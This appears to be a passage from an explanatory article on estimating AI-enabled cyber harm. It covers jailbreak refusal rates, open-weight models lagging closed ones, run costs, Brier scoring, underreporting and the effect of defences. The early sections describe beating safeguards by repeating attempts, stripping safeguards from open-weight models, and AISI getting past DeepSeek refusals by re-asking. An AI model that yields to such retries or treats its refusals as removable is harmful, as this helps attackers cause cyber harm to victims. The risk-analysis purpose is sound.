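OpenAI's tests offer a starting point for estimating that factor, but they don't give its value. In a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI might block the account first, and one answer is rarely enough for a whole attack, but an attacker who finds a trick that works can use it again.

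Open-weight models largely remove this obstacle, because attackers can strip out the safeguards and run the models where the developer can't monitor them. In July 2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on its cyber tests as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks, but only Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November on cyber ranges. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence, because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

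Safeguards hardly affected these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and AISI got around this by asking again a few times.

The cost of attempts fell too. A range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A budget of $1,000 would buy 11 runs with Claude, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the cheapest, also achieved the least. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best models even when it came out. But a weaker model that everyone can get may lead to more harm than a stronger one that few can, because expected harm depends as much on the number of groups using a model as on their chance of success.

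The delay of 4 to 7 months gives defenders some time to prepare. If the same delay applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, open-weight models would match it between March and June 2027. The delay could be longer if open-weight models don't repeat closed models' recent jumps. An estimate of harm for 2027 should allow N to change during the year and should not treat today's safeguards as permanent.

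### Scoring a forecast

Murray and colleagues present their results as illustrations, not forecasts, so nobody can yet score them against events. To make a risk model testable, researchers would have to publish predictions about a countable outcome before it happens, such as the chance that ransomware gangs hit more than 100 small firms in a given country next year. The simulation doesn't yet supply such a number because each of its totals is an estimate of average yearly harm worldwide. Murray and colleagues would have to narrow the estimate to one country and allow for random variation between years.

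The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how good a set of such forecasts was. It is the average squared difference between each forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

B = (1/*n*) Σ (*fᵢ* − *oᵢ*)².

Lower scores are better. Suppose a risk model gave four events chances of 80%, 60%, 30% and 10%, and only the first one happened. The squared differences between forecast and outcome are 0.04, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, so the average, which is the score, is 0.125. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. Someone who knew that one event in four would happen, and said 25% every time, would score about 0.19. The risk model did better than both because it gave the highest chance to the event that happened.

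A company also can't expect to improve its score by understating a risk. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the company forecasts *f*, the expected score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *f* equals *p*.

#### Attacks that nobody reports

Incident counts include only reported attacks. The baseline ransomware model implies about 128 successful attacks a year. If victims reported 30% of them, the count would be about 38, and a reader who ignored underreporting would conclude that the model's estimate was three times too high. If a new law then doubled the reporting rate, the count would double even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

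Forecasters can estimate the missing cases by comparing two lists. Suppose ransomware gangs name 60 victims on their websites, police records contain 50, and 20 firms appear on both lists. The police then know of a third of the named victims. If they also know of a third of all victims, there are 150 in total. This assumes that being named does not affect whether a firm goes to the police. But a firm that the gangs have exposed has less reason to stay silent, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

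#### Defences that improve

A forecast can also prove too high because companies acted on it. If they strengthen their defences after a forecast of 128 attacks and suffer only 60, the forecast may have been right about what would have happened otherwise. But if forecasters can explain any shortfall afterwards by pointing to better defences, a low count can't show that the forecast was wrong.

They can avoid this by publishing the adjustment in advance. Suppose they state that round-the-clock monitoring stops 80% of attacks and that 20% of firms have it. If a survey later finds that 40% of firms had it that year, the chance of success falls from 84% to 68% of what it would be without monitoring, and the forecast falls from 128 to about 104. If the count, corrected for reporting, is still 60, the forecast was too high. They can do the same for access by publishing one forecast for a year in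 which a capable open-weight model appears and another for a year in which none does.

Even an accurate forecast of total attacks would not show that the estimate of AI's effect was right, because nobody can observe the same year without AI. Comparing types of attack gives a better test. In SaferAI's models, the AI of late 2025 increases phishing by amateurs the most and reduces ransomware attacks on large companies. If reporting rates and defences for each type stay about the same over time, reports of amateur phishing should grow faster than reports of ransomware at large companies. Steady reporting rates cancel out when we compare growth, so the test would work even if most attacks were never reported.
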